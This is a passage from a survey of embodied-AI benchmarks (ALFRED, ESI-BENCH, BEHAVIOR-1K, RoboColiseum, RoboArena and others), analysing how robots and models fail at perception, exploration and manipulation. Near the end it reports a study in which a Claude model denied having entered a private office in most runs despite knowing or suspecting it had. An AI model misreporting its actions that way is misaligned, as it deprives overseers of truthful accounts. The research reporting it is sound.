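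The high scores for choosing actions should be read with more caution, because GPT-4-turbo scored 42% in action planning without the images, higher than GPT-4.1 scored with them. Some wrong options must therefore be implausible enough to reject from the wording alone.

Feng, Kang and colleagues also asked whether skill with single images carries over. They compared the scores with those on OmniSpatial, a broad test of spatial reasoning about single images:

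| Model | OmniSpatial (one view) | MV-RoboBench (several views) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B | 49 | 23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52 | 31 |
| o4-mini | 53 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 59 | 56 |
| Random choice | 25 | 20 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini score nearly the same on single images but differ by 15 points on multiple images. Most models without built-in reasoning did reasonably well on OmniSpatial but stayed close to chance on MV-RoboBench. A good single-view score is therefore weak evidence that a model can combine views. However, OmniSpatial also covers traffic scenes and abstract patterns and includes few robots, so the difference in subject matter could explain part of the gap.

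A more direct check changes only the number of images. When Feng, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-5 one view instead of several, its distance-judgement score fell by about 19 points, so it was getting information from the additional cameras even though it was poor at matching across views. Artificial extra views were less useful. For GPT-4.1, adding a computer-generated view from a point between two cameras lowered the average score by about 2 points, and adding an estimated depth map raised it by about 3.

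The same weakness can make a real robot fail. *RoboPIN* (2026) presents a model that marks points in the images as it reasons about them. In one experiment, a robot had to pick up a duck from behind two toys and place it on a plate in front of them, which required more than one camera. The new model succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts. One comparison model succeeded once and another never did, and both tended to rely on the fixed camera alone. Twenty attempts are enough to establish a difference of that size, but the new model's own developers ran the experiment, and it covered only one kind of task.

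## What is tested when the agent must explore to find what it needs?

In the multi-view tests, the researchers chose the camera positions, but a robot fetching a mug from an unfamiliar kitchen has to choose its own. It must decide which way to walk, which doors to open and when it has seen enough.

### ALFRED: household chores through one camera

*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) is a test of this kind that researchers still use. It has 25,743 written instructions for chores in 120 simulated rooms, such as rinsing a mug and placing it in the coffee maker. The agent sees the room only through its own camera. At each step it picks one of 13 actions, such as moving ahead, turning or opening something. To handle an object, it must also mark the object's pixels in the image. The demonstrations average 50 steps.

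Each instruction consists of a one-sentence goal and step-by-step directions such as "Walk to the coffee maker on the right." The directions include where things are, so an agent given only the goal has to search more.

A classical planner produced the demonstrations from a PDDL description of the whole room. The agent never sees that description, and this affects the scoring. Task success is 1 if every goal condition holds at the end and 0 otherwise. Goal-condition success gives partial credit. If the task is to put a hot potato slice on the counter, and the agent slices the potato and puts a cold slice there, it meets two of four conditions and scores 50%. A path-weighted version of either score s also penalises long routes:

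p = s × L* / max(L*, L)

L* is the number of actions in the demonstration and L is the number the agent took, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the demonstration gets half the credit. The planner that produced the demonstration already knew where the mug was and didn't have to search. An agent that opens three cupboards before finding the mug therefore loses credit even if it searched as well as possible.

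The best of the original models completed 4.0% of the test tasks in rooms from its training, and none completed more than 0.5% in new rooms. Five people using the same camera view and actions completed 91% of 100 tasks in new rooms. Shridhar and colleagues also tested single steps by following the demonstration up to each step and then letting the model take over. In new rooms, their strongest model scored about 90% on heating and cooling things, but only 22% on reaching an object and 21% on picking one up.

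Scores have since risen a lot. *AtomTree* (2026) presents a system that receives only the goal sentence and doesn't train on the demonstrations. It completes 39.9% of the test tasks in familiar rooms and 41.2% in new ones. *RePlan-Bot* (2026) reports 49.2% in familiar rooms. The gap between familiar and new rooms used to be large. *ESCAPE* (2026) reports that an older system, MOCA, completes 26.8% in familiar rooms and 7.7% in new ones. AtomTree probably has no such gap because it never learned from demonstrations in the familiar rooms. These systems still complete only about half as many tasks as people do.

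### The same chores in text

An ALFRED agent can fail because it misreads an image or because the image doesn't show what it needs. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) lets researchers separate these two causes by turning six of ALFRED's seven kinds of chore into text games. A program writes each game's descriptions from a PDDL model of the room, so the agent has no images to interpret.

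The text still leaves facts out. An example game on the project website for *Aligning Text and Embodied Environments for Interactive Learning*, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, opens with a list of furniture that includes a bed, a desk, a safe, five shelves and three drawers. The task involves an alarm clock, which isn't on the list. The text mentions what is in or on a piece of furniture only after the agent goes to it and, in some cases, opens it.

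Images and hidden information can therefore occur separately or together:

| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Every relevant fact available at the start | PlanBench | ViPlan's Blocksworld |
| Some facts available only after the agent goes and looks | ALFWorld's text games | ALFRED |

The researchers trained an agent called BUTLER in the text games and then moved it to the simulator without further training. There, an object detector turned each image into a sentence like those in the games, and a route-finding program carried out commands such as "go to the fridge". The table gives the share of tasks completed, in percent, by an agent trained on all six kinds of chore:

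| Version | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Text game | 40 | 35 |
| Simulator, with perfect object detection and instant movement | 37 | 26 |
| Simulator, with BUTLER's own detector and route-finding | 19 | 10 |
| Simulator, with goals in people's own words | 8 | 3 |

BUTLER failed at least 60% of the tasks when it worked only in text. Imperfect detection and movement lowered its success rate by another 16 to 18 points. When detection and movement were perfect, its success rate in familiar rooms was only slightly lower in the simulator than in text, which suggests that much of what it learned in text carried over. Training in text was also seven times faster than training in the simulator, and it led to better results in the simulator.

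The text score doesn't show how much of the failure comes from hidden facts, because BUTLER was a small model by current standards and might have failed even with the complete list of facts. Testing it on a version of the games that listed every object's location would settle this. Exploration in the simulator runs was also easier than it looks, because BUTLER started with a map of the furniture and only had to find the object.

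The last row of the table shows how much results depend on how the goal is worded, since the other rows use goals that a program generated from templates. Bang and colleagues trained a vision-language model on ALFRED chores in 2026. They kept ALFWorld's 134 tasks in new rooms and added freely worded versions, for a total of 429 tasks.

### One view, random views or chosen views

An agent that explores gets more images than one that stands still, and it also chooses them. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two advantages in *ESI-BENCH*, a benchmark of 3,081 questions about simulated rooms. The questions are of 29 types, such as whether two teddy bears are touching or whether a chestnut is inside a glass or behind it. GPT-4o proposed the questions, and people checked that each was answerable and that the starting view didn't give the answer away.

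They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 and human volunteers under four conditions:

- **One view:** a single image from the starting position.
- **Random views:** 30 images from a random route through the scene.
- **Active exploration:** up to 30 steps of moving, turning and handling objects before answering.
- **Right views:** the images from a route that reveals the answer.

Here is the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the 29 kinds of question with equal weight:

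| | One view | Random views | Active exploration | Right views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38 | 38 | 50 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 40 | 39 | 52 | 71 |
| Humans | 48 | 49 | 75 | 83 |

The model did no better with thirty random images than with one. Hong and colleagues suggest that the images may miss the spot that matters, that the useless ones may distract the model, and that the model has no information about how one position relates to the next. They say that selecting or aligning the images might work better. The score for one view is close to guesswork, since a model given only the text of the question averaged 37%.

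Models scored about 12 points higher when they explored for themselves. Some of that gain is unrelated to where they looked, because an exploring agent can also pick up the glass or pour it out, and no set of random photographs can replace those actions.

With the right views, both models gained another 19 points or so. Hong and colleagues conclude that most failures come from choosing poor actions rather than from weak perception. Whether "most" is accurate depends on the comparison. GPT-5 got about half the questions wrong when it explored, and the right views corrected about 40% of those failures. But people with the right views also got 17% wrong, so a perfect score may not be a fair target. When it explored, GPT-5 scored 32 points below those people, and poor choices of what to do and where to look explain about 60% of that gap.

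The average covers very different kinds of question, as these four show for GPT-5:

| Question | One view | Active exploration | Right views |
|---|---|---|---|
| How can all the toys fit into the boxes? | 45.0 | 42.5 | 95.0 |
| Are the objects touching? | 40.0 | 64.2 | 90.0 |
| How many objects are there, with some partly hidden? | 3.3 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| What shape do the objects form? | 25.3 | 26.0 | 26.0 |

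With the toys, the model could answer but couldn't find the evidence. With the shapes, a perfect viewpoint didn't help, because GPT-5 couldn't tell whether three cups formed an equilateral triangle even when it looked straight at them. From the starting view alone, Gemini scored 28% on shapes with the image and 71% with a description built from the simulator's exact 3D positions.

People reached a view that could separate competing answers or count against their first impression in 63% of attempts, compared with 29% for GPT-5 and 32% for Gemini. They changed their answer after a new view in 41% of attempts, compared with 16% for GPT-5 and 19% for Gemini. In one example, a model mistook a piano for a cupboard, moved backward and to the left, and became more confident without ever looking from an angle that could have proved it wrong.

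Allowing more steps didn't help much. Gemini's score rose quickly up to about 15 steps, levelled off by 30 and fell slightly after 40.

### When the agent only has to notice

*AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to search but still requires the agent to react to the situation. Its 108 tasks use the same simulator as ALFRED, but a "find" command takes the agent straight to any object. The tasks are difficult because the same instruction can require different actions. For example, if the task is to drink coffee from a mug and then wash and store it, the mug may be clean, dirty or already full, and the sink may be full of other things.

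As in ViPlan, the simulator carries out only the first step of each plan. The model then gets a new image, the previous image and the word "success" or "failure", without a reason. Tupini and colleagues withheld the reasons because, in several older benchmarks, detailed error messages let agents do well without looking. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with and without images:

| Model | Images | No images | No images, but reasons for each failure |
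|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5 | 36.1 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5 | 35.2 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.3 | 25.0 | – |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.8 | 21.9 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4 | 13.9 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o | 23.4 | 4.2 | 8.6 |

Images at least doubled every score here, so the strong models were using them. Qwen did better with error messages but no images than with images but no error messages, which supports the decision to withhold the reasons for errors.

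Even so, Claude completed more than a third of the tasks blind. One likely explanation is that some tasks have a plan that works in every case. For example, an agent that always washes the mug doesn't need to see whether it is dirty, as long as the extra steps fit within the step limit. That limit is 1.5 to 2 times the length of a known solution, with a minimum of 15 steps.

Removing the previous image lowered the scores of Kimi, GPT-4o and GLM-4.6V but slightly raised those of Claude, to 77.8%, and Gemini, to 78.7%, so Tupini and colleagues' statement that it lowers performance doesn't hold for every model. According to Microsoft's announcement of *AsgardBench*, models commonly tried to clean mugs that weren't in the sink, repeated the same actions, misread whether something was on or clean, and lost track of their progress.

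These scores are far higher than ALFRED's, but the comparison says little about progress, because AsgardBench leaves out walking, searching and marking pixels.

### Separate tests for separate skills

*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces NativeEmbodied, a benchmark with no "find" command. The model has to navigate by giving distances and angles, such as "move ahead 0.5 metres" or "rotate right 30 degrees".

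Three kinds of task combine several skills. In exploration, the agent answers questions about a room, such as how many ladles are in view somewhere in it. In search, it has to approach an object and line up a crosshair with it. In interaction, it moves an object from one place to another. Four simpler tasks isolate one skill each: describing what is visible, aiming the camera at a visible object, walking to a visible object, and planning with walking made automatic. The benchmark has 1,085 problems in total. Peng and colleagues tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier; here are five of them, with scores in percent:

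| Model | Exploration | Search | Interaction | Describing | Aiming | Walking | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 52 | 35 | 38 | 84 | 64 | 63 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 14 | 34 | 81 | 45 | 42 | 68 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 38 | 5 | 36 | 80 | 39 | 53 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 33 | 2 | 8 | 76 | 13 | 61 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25 | 0 | 0 | 67 | 4 | 19 | 4 |

The search score also depends heavily on whether the agent can walk to the object and then aim at it. If success at these two steps were independent, o3's measured rates imply that it would complete both in about 40% of cases (0.64 × 0.63). Its actual search score was 35%, so having to look for the object may have lowered its score only slightly. The same estimate for Gemini is 19%, and it scored 14%. Claude scored only 5% against an estimate of 21%, so search itself may account for more of its failures.

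Guessing may raise the exploration scores. The smallest Qwen model completed no search or interaction tasks but still answered 25% of the exploration questions correctly, probably in good part by guessing.

To find out what limited the agents, Peng and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet help with one skill at a time. Giving it a correct description of each image made little difference. Help with walking or planning improved exploration and interaction, and a command that aimed the camera automatically helped most in search. These results are consistent with Hong and colleagues' conclusion that seeing is often not the main obstacle, but they come from only one model.

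Peng and colleagues also saw agents stop too early. In one case, the agent counted one ladle and ended the episode with that answer, although the room contained two.

### Eight simulators, one set of rules

The ALFRED-style tests all use indoor rooms from the same simulator, so a model might do well because it suits that simulator. *SpatialWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) offers 760 tasks from eight simulated environments through one interface. The environments include homes, a driving simulator, a city, homes shared by several agents, and simple 3D games. At each step the agent receives one camera image, with no map or list of objects, and replies with a high-level action in text. A program checks the final state, so any route to the goal counts.

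Gao and colleagues tested 15 general models without training them on any of the environments. GPT-5 did best, at 17.4% overall and 14.4% without the games. The open model Qwen-3.5 reached 14.1% overall. These scores are well below the 40% to 50% that recent systems reach on ALFRED, but those systems were built for ALFRED's chores.

The 15 models averaged 50.2% on physical tasks that mainly required handling objects, but only 4.2% on tasks that also required navigation. GPT-5's score fell from 69.4% to 12.1%. On tasks that only required reaching a place or object, the best score was 8.6%.

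This is the clearest sign in any of these benchmarks that performance collapses when the agent has to move around to find things, but three other differences could contribute. The combined tasks are longer, which gives the agent more chances to fail. Many of the travel tasks take place in streets, where route-finding matters more than searching cupboards. The step limit is 2g + 10, where g is the number of actions in a human reference solution. If the reference takes 10 actions, the agent gets 30, which may be too few for a thorough search if the human went straight to the object.

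The effects of the camera settings also suggest that the agent is missing information. Sharper images barely changed the results, while a wider field of view generally improved them, up to a point. Gao and colleagues still kept the angle at 60 degrees, which they consider closer to human first-person vision.

### Remembering what is out of view

An agent that searches a room also has to remember what it has already seen. In these benchmarks, the software around the model does part of this by keeping a record of recent turns. NativeEmbodied keeps the last 20 turns of an episode that may run to 30 steps, so an object seen at step 3 is no longer in the record by step 25. SpatialWorld keeps the last 30. When an agent searches the same drawer twice, the cause may be the length of the record rather than the model's ability to use it.

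AsgardBench shows the model only the current and previous images and a list of past actions, so the model writes notes to itself, which the software returns on the next turn. For example, a note can remind the model that a plate is dirty after it turns away to fetch a sponge. Removing the notes lowered Kimi-K2.5's score from 69% to 61% but raised GPT-4o's from 23% to 30%. Tupini and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from such mixed results.

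A test of memory needs questions that the current image can't answer. One of the 29 kinds of question in the benchmark by Hong and colleagues comes close. The agent has to work out what changed in the scene while it wasn't looking. Many different changes could have led to what the current image shows, so the agent has to compare that image with what it saw before.

From a single view, GPT-5 answered 41% of these questions correctly and people answered 39%, which shows how often guessing succeeds. With active exploration, GPT-5 reached 51%, Gemini 47% and people 71%. With the right views, GPT-5 reached 77%, Gemini 75% and people 81%.

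GPT-5 scores 26 points lower when it explores than when it is given the right views, and the gap reflects more than forgetting. An exploring model receives its current image and short written summaries of earlier steps, so it can lose a detail that the summaries left out. It may also never have looked at the object that changed. A model given the right views gets the images together and can compare them directly.

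VSI-SUPER, a 2025 benchmark that Hong and colleagues cite, tests long-term recall and continuous counting with a fixed sequence of observations. The model can't get the full count from a single frame, and it can't fail by looking in the wrong place because it doesn't choose its views. This also means that VSI-SUPER doesn't test whether an agent can use what it remembers to decide where to look next.

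Researchers could test that by running the same agent in the same rooms with and without a complete list of the places it has searched and what it found there. Tao and colleagues ran a similar test with Battleship.

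## What is added when the agent must also control a robot body?

The agents in the last section had to find the mug but did little of the handling. In ALFRED, the agent marks the mug's pixels and the simulator does the grasping. ViPlan's simulator skips arm movements altogether.

PDDL makes the same assumption, so `unstack blue purple` always has its listed effects when its preconditions hold. A real gripper has to reach the blue block from a workable angle, close on it firmly and lift it without touching anything else. The block can slip, and the gripper can knock over the purple one.

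Failed movements add up over a plan, as a grounder's wrong answers do. If each of the four actions in the three-block plan works 90% of the time, the whole plan works 66% of the time. If the robot notices every failure and gets one more try at each action, each action works 99% of the time and the plan 96%. Raising the success rate of a single try to 98%, without retries, would give 92%. The calculation assumes that a failed try does no damage, but a dropped cup may break or roll out of reach.

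An action can also succeed and still leave the robot badly placed for the next one. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Rui and colleagues in which completing one household skill did not always leave the robot able to start the next. In PDDL, `(holding cup)` is true however the gripper holds the cup, but a robot gripping it by the wrong side may be unable to put it on a low shelf.

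### Household tasks in BEHAVIOR-1K

BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark from Stanford University, requires the agent to carry out the whole task, from driving between rooms to closing the gripper. According to Stanford's *2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge*, it consists of 1,000 activity definitions, 50 interactive scenes, around 10,000 objects and a simulator called OmniGibson, which models rigid objects, soft objects and liquids.

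Most published results come from a yearly challenge that uses part of it. The 2026 edition has 100 full-length tasks in seven scenes, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The simulated robot has a wheeled base, a jointed torso and two arms with grippers. Its policy receives images and depth from a camera on the head and one on each wrist, plus readings from the robot's joints. People recorded 200 demonstrations of each task by remote control, averaging just under six minutes each. The robot used by He, Ye and colleagues receives 23 numbers, 30 times a second, to control its base, torso, arms and grippers. A task of average length therefore takes about 10,500 commands, compared with 4 to 15 actions for a ViPlan chore.

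An episode ends after 1.5 times the average human time for the task. A robot that needs four tries at every grasp can therefore run out of time even if its plan is perfect.

Each episode scores the share of goal conditions the robot met, like ALFRED's goal-condition success, and the average of these is the Q-score. Let s be the share of episodes with full success and f the average share of conditions met in the failed ones. Then

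Q = s + (1 − s) · f

The last column of the table gives f, calculated from the other two with this formula. All scores are from hidden test scenes.

| Entry | Tasks | Full success | Q-score | Conditions met in failed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective, winner in 2025 | 50 | 12.4% | 0.260 | 16% |
| The North Star, winner in 2026 | 100 | 48.2% | 0.683 | 39% |
| IF1001, second in 2026 | 100 | 41.2% | 0.615 | 35% |
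| Cyber, third in 2026 | 100 | 39.6% | 0.596 | 33% |

The 2026 tasks include all 50 from 2025, so results can be compared more fairly over time. IF1001, the team of He, Ye and colleagues, scored 0.588 on the old tasks in its own runs, more than double the 2025 winner's score, with a quarter less time per episode. Even so, the best system still fails more than half of these tasks.

Many of those failures seem to come from unreliability. He, Ye and colleagues also took the best result from any earlier version of their system for each starting scene, which raises full success from 41% to 79.5%. No single version could be expected to score 79.5%, because picking the best of many runs rewards luck, but the result does mean that few of the scenes were entirely beyond the system.

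### What a partial score can and can't tell

On its *Challenge Leaderboard*, Stanford calls the Q-score a smoother and more reliable way to compare policies than a yes-or-no success rate. That matters when most entries fail most tasks, as they did in 2025, because two systems that never finish a task both have a success rate of zero, even if one always gets halfway.

The same Q-score can describe quite different behaviour. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports results for each task over ten episodes, and cooking a frozen pie and tidying a bathroom both have a Q-score of 0.700. The system cooked the pie in seven episodes and earned no credit in the other three. It fully tidied the bathroom in only two, so it must have met about 63% of the conditions on average in the other eight. Someone who wants to use the robot would need to know whether it usually finishes the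 job but sometimes fails completely, or usually leaves part of the job undone.

Partial credit also depends on how the goal is divided into conditions. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* that the task of attaching a camera to a tripod gives no credit for a camera that is almost attached. A robot that carries the camera across the room but misses the screw by a few millimetres scores zero, the same as a robot that never moves.

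### How the robots fail

Larchenko and colleagues won the 2025 challenge and came ninth in 2026. They watched both systems' failures on the same ten tasks and labelled the causes by hand, splitting an episode equally among its causes when it had several. Full success rose from 20% to 36%. The number of failures they attributed to doing things in the wrong order dropped from 13.0 to 6.7, and falls from 7.2 to 4.5. But dexterity failures, mostly inaccurate picking up and placing, rose from 29.8 to 32.2.

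Fewer episodes ended early because of a fall or a skipped step, so more of them reached the difficult grasps. The robot hadn't become clumsier. Because the labels record only what stopped the robot, fixing one weakness can make another look worse.

Some of the ordering mistakes come from hidden information. He, Ye and colleagues note that similar images can occur at different stages of a task and call for different actions. Different tasks can also look alike, since 17 of the 100 start in the same kitchen. The researchers gave their policy two extra images, from one and two seconds earlier, and a separate model that estimates how far the task has progressed. Replacing a simple clock with this estimate raised full success from 25.2% to 26.9%, which is not much more than the variation between repeated runs. Correct stage information isn't always enough. In a book-packing task, Larchenko and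 colleagues checked that their policy had the correct stage, but it still sometimes reached for the books before putting the box in place.

Recovering from mistakes is hard to learn from the demonstrations because the people who recorded them rarely made any. Larchenko and colleagues write that many episodes end after a single failed grasp. When they added examples of recovery to the training data for turning on a radio, the success rate rose from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. They lacked the resources to do this for 100 tasks. Their 2026 policy nevertheless began to recover more often without any such examples. For instance, after dropping a beetroot, it picked it up and carried on. They think training on more tasks gave the policy more actions to use after a mistake.

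### Language models as drivers

For 14 of the tasks, Larchenko and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model from September 2026, control the robot. It wrote short programs that set one goal at a time, such as a position for the gripper, and an ordinary controller turned each goal into joint movements. Astra received no contact or force readings, so it had to infer from the images and the position of the fingers whether it was holding something, whereas in PDDL the state lists whether the hand is empty.

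Astra's average Q-score on these tasks was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy. The team chose the tasks because the policy did poorly on them and, in most cases, because Astra had already done better in trials, so the gap would be smaller on the full set. He, Ye and colleagues also cite a less selective result from another team, SenseNova, whose system used GPT-6 Astra and ran one episode of each of the 100 tasks. It completed 37% of them, fewer than the challenge winner, and used an average of over 70 million tokens and 400 minutes per task, including preparation.

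The simulator's biggest simplification is that it pauses while Astra thinks. Larchenko and colleagues' Astra episodes took about 17 times longer than the events they simulated, whereas in a real kitchen a tipping cup would keep falling while the model computed its response. The rules of the 2026 challenge announced a timer for each response to keep policies responsive, and IF1001 designed its system to make at least one prediction per second.

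Results also depend on what the model is allowed to control. Anthropic tested somewhat older models and found that they mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly but could complete navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. Larchenko and colleagues similarly found that rewording the prompts helped less than measuring positions from depth images, after earlier estimates had made grasps miss by centimetres, and limiting the speed of the base, which stopped the robot from falling over.

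### A humanoid with five practice runs

AA-Robotics-Sim, published in November 2026, tests whether language models can learn to operate a body they haven't used before. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gives each model a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten tasks:

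| Task | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Toy piano | the last keys pressed match the given melody |
| Chess | the board shows checkmate in one move, and the hand is open |
| Abacus | the beads show the correct sum |
| Box to shelf | the box rests on the right shelf, hands away |
| Dishwasher | the dish rests in the rack, hands away |
| Laundry | every piece is in the drum |
| Conveyor | the part sits fully in the cart that the conveyor brings, and the hand is open |
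| Pour-over coffee | at least 150 ml goes through the dripper and at most 5% spills |
| Watering plants | every pot gets at least 60 ml and at most 20% spills |
| Walking | the robot reaches the goal without moving a package |

For each task, the model has five practice episodes in a row, each in a new scene. Afterwards it keeps only the files it wrote, such as notes and code. It then faces ten test scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, and with changed details such as the melody or the height of the shelf. It starts each test scene with a fresh copy of its files, so nothing it learns in one can help it in the next. Full success scores 100, and partial progress earns part of that.

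| Model | Full successes in 100 episodes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

The two-episode gap between Fable and Sol could easily be due to chance. Astra's lead is probably real, but its total is a poor guide to what it can do. Every model succeeded in every walking episode, and Astra also succeeded in every piano, abacus and conveyor episode. Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. On the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes.

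The failures are just as concentrated. In 90 dishwasher episodes across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack. No model got any laundry into the machine. So a model can work out a checkmate or a sum, and press the right key or slide the right bead, but still be unable to put a plate in a rack. The perfect walking scores don't contradict the poor results in SpatialWorld, where agents had to find their way through homes and streets, because walking to a goal around a package is much easier than searching for something.

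### Taking away feedback, depth and history

RoboColiseum is a set of simulated tasks for robots with two arms. Its developers compared four language models with trained robot policies. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the percentage scores on the benchmark's four tracks. Each task's score is the average over its steps, so it includes partial credit.

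| Track | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 4 Argon | Best policy listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 97 | 99 | 96 | 86 | 90 |
| Spatial reasoning | 83 | 78 | 78 | 69 | 74 |
| General manipulation | 47 | 46 | 40 | 39 | 66 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 79 | 80 | 70 | 73 | 87 |

The language models do well when the difficulty lies in picking the right object, and fall behind the trained policies on scooping, pouring and sorting. (Gemini ran with less reasoning than the others, because its responses were too slow otherwise.)

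More unusually, Huang and colleagues also reran Astra with parts of its input removed. The full system receives camera images, noisy depth readings, the robot's joint positions, a record of recent decisions, and, after each movement, a report of how far the result differed from the request. In the table, a "decision" is one action proposed by the model, and a "step" is one command sent to the robot.

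| Version | Tasks | Successes | Decisions per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | ten object-picking tasks | 9 of 10 | 16.7 | 118.8 |
| No report on movement errors | same | 8 of 10 | 35.6 | 146.0 |
| No depth | same | 8 of 10 | 21.0 | 158.2 |
| No description of the gripper | same | 7 of 10 | 51.6 | 186.6 |
| Full system | block-in-box, four layouts | 4 of 4 | 27.5 | 228.8 |
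| No history | same | 2 of 4 | 66.5 | 355.3 |

Each version ran once per task, so the drop from 90% to 80% comes from a single episode and could be chance. The differences in effort are more informative. Without the report on movement errors, Astra solved nearly as many tasks but needed twice as many decisions, apparently because it had more trouble detecting whether a movement had worked. Without depth data, it had to estimate distances from flat images and sent the robot a third more commands.

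In another version, when the gripper couldn't reach the exact position requested, the controller made an approximate movement instead of refusing and asking for a new plan, as the normal system would. Astra then solved all ten tasks, but needed almost three times as many decisions because it had to correct the approximations.

For an agent with no record of its attempts, the block-placement task is partially observable even on a small table with good cameras. In the history experiment, the versions with and without history both received current images, depth and the report on the last movement. In the two layouts that failed without history, Astra picked up the block and then repeatedly tried the same placement. The block, the box and the gripper were still visible to the cameras, but current images don't show which placements have already failed. A failed attempt should change Astra's belief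 about where the opening is, as an empty cupboard does in the mug problem, but Astra can't make that update without a record of past attempts.

The full system succeeded in all four layouts and Astra without history in two, but with so few runs, a result this favorable to the full system would occur about one time in five even if history made no difference. The way the runs failed is better evidence than the success counts. In the two layouts that Astra solved without history, it took about as long as the full system (65 minutes versus the full system's 81, and 55 versus 47). In the two where it failed, it kept repeating itself for over three hours. History seems to help little while things go well but matter a great deal once something has gone wrong.

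### Seeing, planning or moving?

An agent that must also control a robot body can fail by moving badly, as well as by misreading images or planning badly. A success rate for the whole task combines all three kinds of failure.

In RoboColiseum, all four language models scored zero on stacking bowls, a task in the spatial reasoning track, because they kept failing to grasp the rim until they ran out of steps. The zero is therefore misleading as a measure of spatial reasoning. In another task, Astra held a pot badly, but held it more securely once the researchers told it where and how to grip. So the arm could do the movement, but Astra didn't know how to hold a pot.

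Another way to separate the causes is to give a model the same situation with and without a body. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. In text, the models nearly always behaved well. When they controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary use, but the text results rule out the explanation that the model considers it acceptable to give a toddler a knife. Poor perception can't explain every failure, because Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had.

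Partial credit helps by showing roughly how far the robot got, but it can't identify the weak skill. Take a task with five skills in a row, where any failure ends the episode and each completed skill earns a fifth of the credit:

| Success rate of the five skills | Whole task | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 84% each | 42% | 0.61 |
| 50% for the first, 95% for the rest | 41% | 0.45 |
| 50% for the last, 95% for the rest | 41% | 0.79 |

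The success rate hardly distinguishes the three robots. Partial credit does, but it gives the last two very different scores even though they have the same weakness. The scores differ because the weak skill comes at a different point in the task.

Testing each skill by itself gives the missing figures. He, Ye and colleagues describe two such tests for BEHAVIOR. Behavior-Skill covers 34 kinds of skill and starts each one from a valid state in the middle of a task, so a robot that always fails at the fridge door is still tested on the later steps. ManiUnit also loads a saved state from the middle of a task, and it has a separate success condition for each skill. It also shifts the robot's base and joints slightly to measure how sensitive the skill is to its starting position.

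Those shifts matter because a saved state is often tidier than the one the robot's earlier actions produce. If a robot opens the fridge 95% of the time from a good position but usually arrives half a metre too far to the left, the skill test will overstate how often it opens the door in a full task. Comparing the product of the separate skill scores with the whole-task score would show how much the robot loses in the transitions between skills.

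## Are real-robot tests better evidence than simulations?

Most of the scores in the last section came from simulators. BEHAVIOR-1K, AA-Robotics-Sim and RoboColiseum all calculate what happens when a gripper closes on a cup, and the calculation can be wrong about friction, liquids or soft materials. Tests on a physical robot avoid these errors, but every trial takes someone's time, nobody can restore a scene exactly, and researchers often stop after ten or twenty trials.

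### How researchers test a real robot

In a real-robot test, someone arranges the scene, and the robot tries the task until it succeeds or runs out of time. A person then usually judges the result and resets the scene, whereas a simulator does both automatically. In the lab, small differences in where a cup stands or how the light falls can change the outcome.

The expense limits how many systems are tested on real robots. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* discusses HomeRobot, a Meta benchmark in which a robot had to find an object in a home and move it somewhere else. About 60 teams entered, and the organisers tested three teams' systems on a real robot, a $25,000 model.

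Labs have tried to make real-robot results comparable by using standard sets of objects, contests at a fixed site, and shared robots that outside teams operate remotely (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*). A shared robot gives every team the same hardware, but someone has to maintain it for years, and the results come from one set of tables and lamps. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind AA-Robotics-Sim, also has a physical benchmark. In AA-Robotics v0.1, a preview from October 2026, language models control robot arms in the firm's lab.

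Robots can also do most of the testing themselves. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a system that runs trials on real robots with over 99% less human time, and its scores closely match those from tests run by people.

### Blind comparisons in RoboArena

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the two robot policies in a comparison face the same conditions, which can differ from one comparison to the next. A tester sets up any scene, writes any instruction, and runs the two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policies they are. The policies run on remote servers, and the tester's computer receives only their network addresses.

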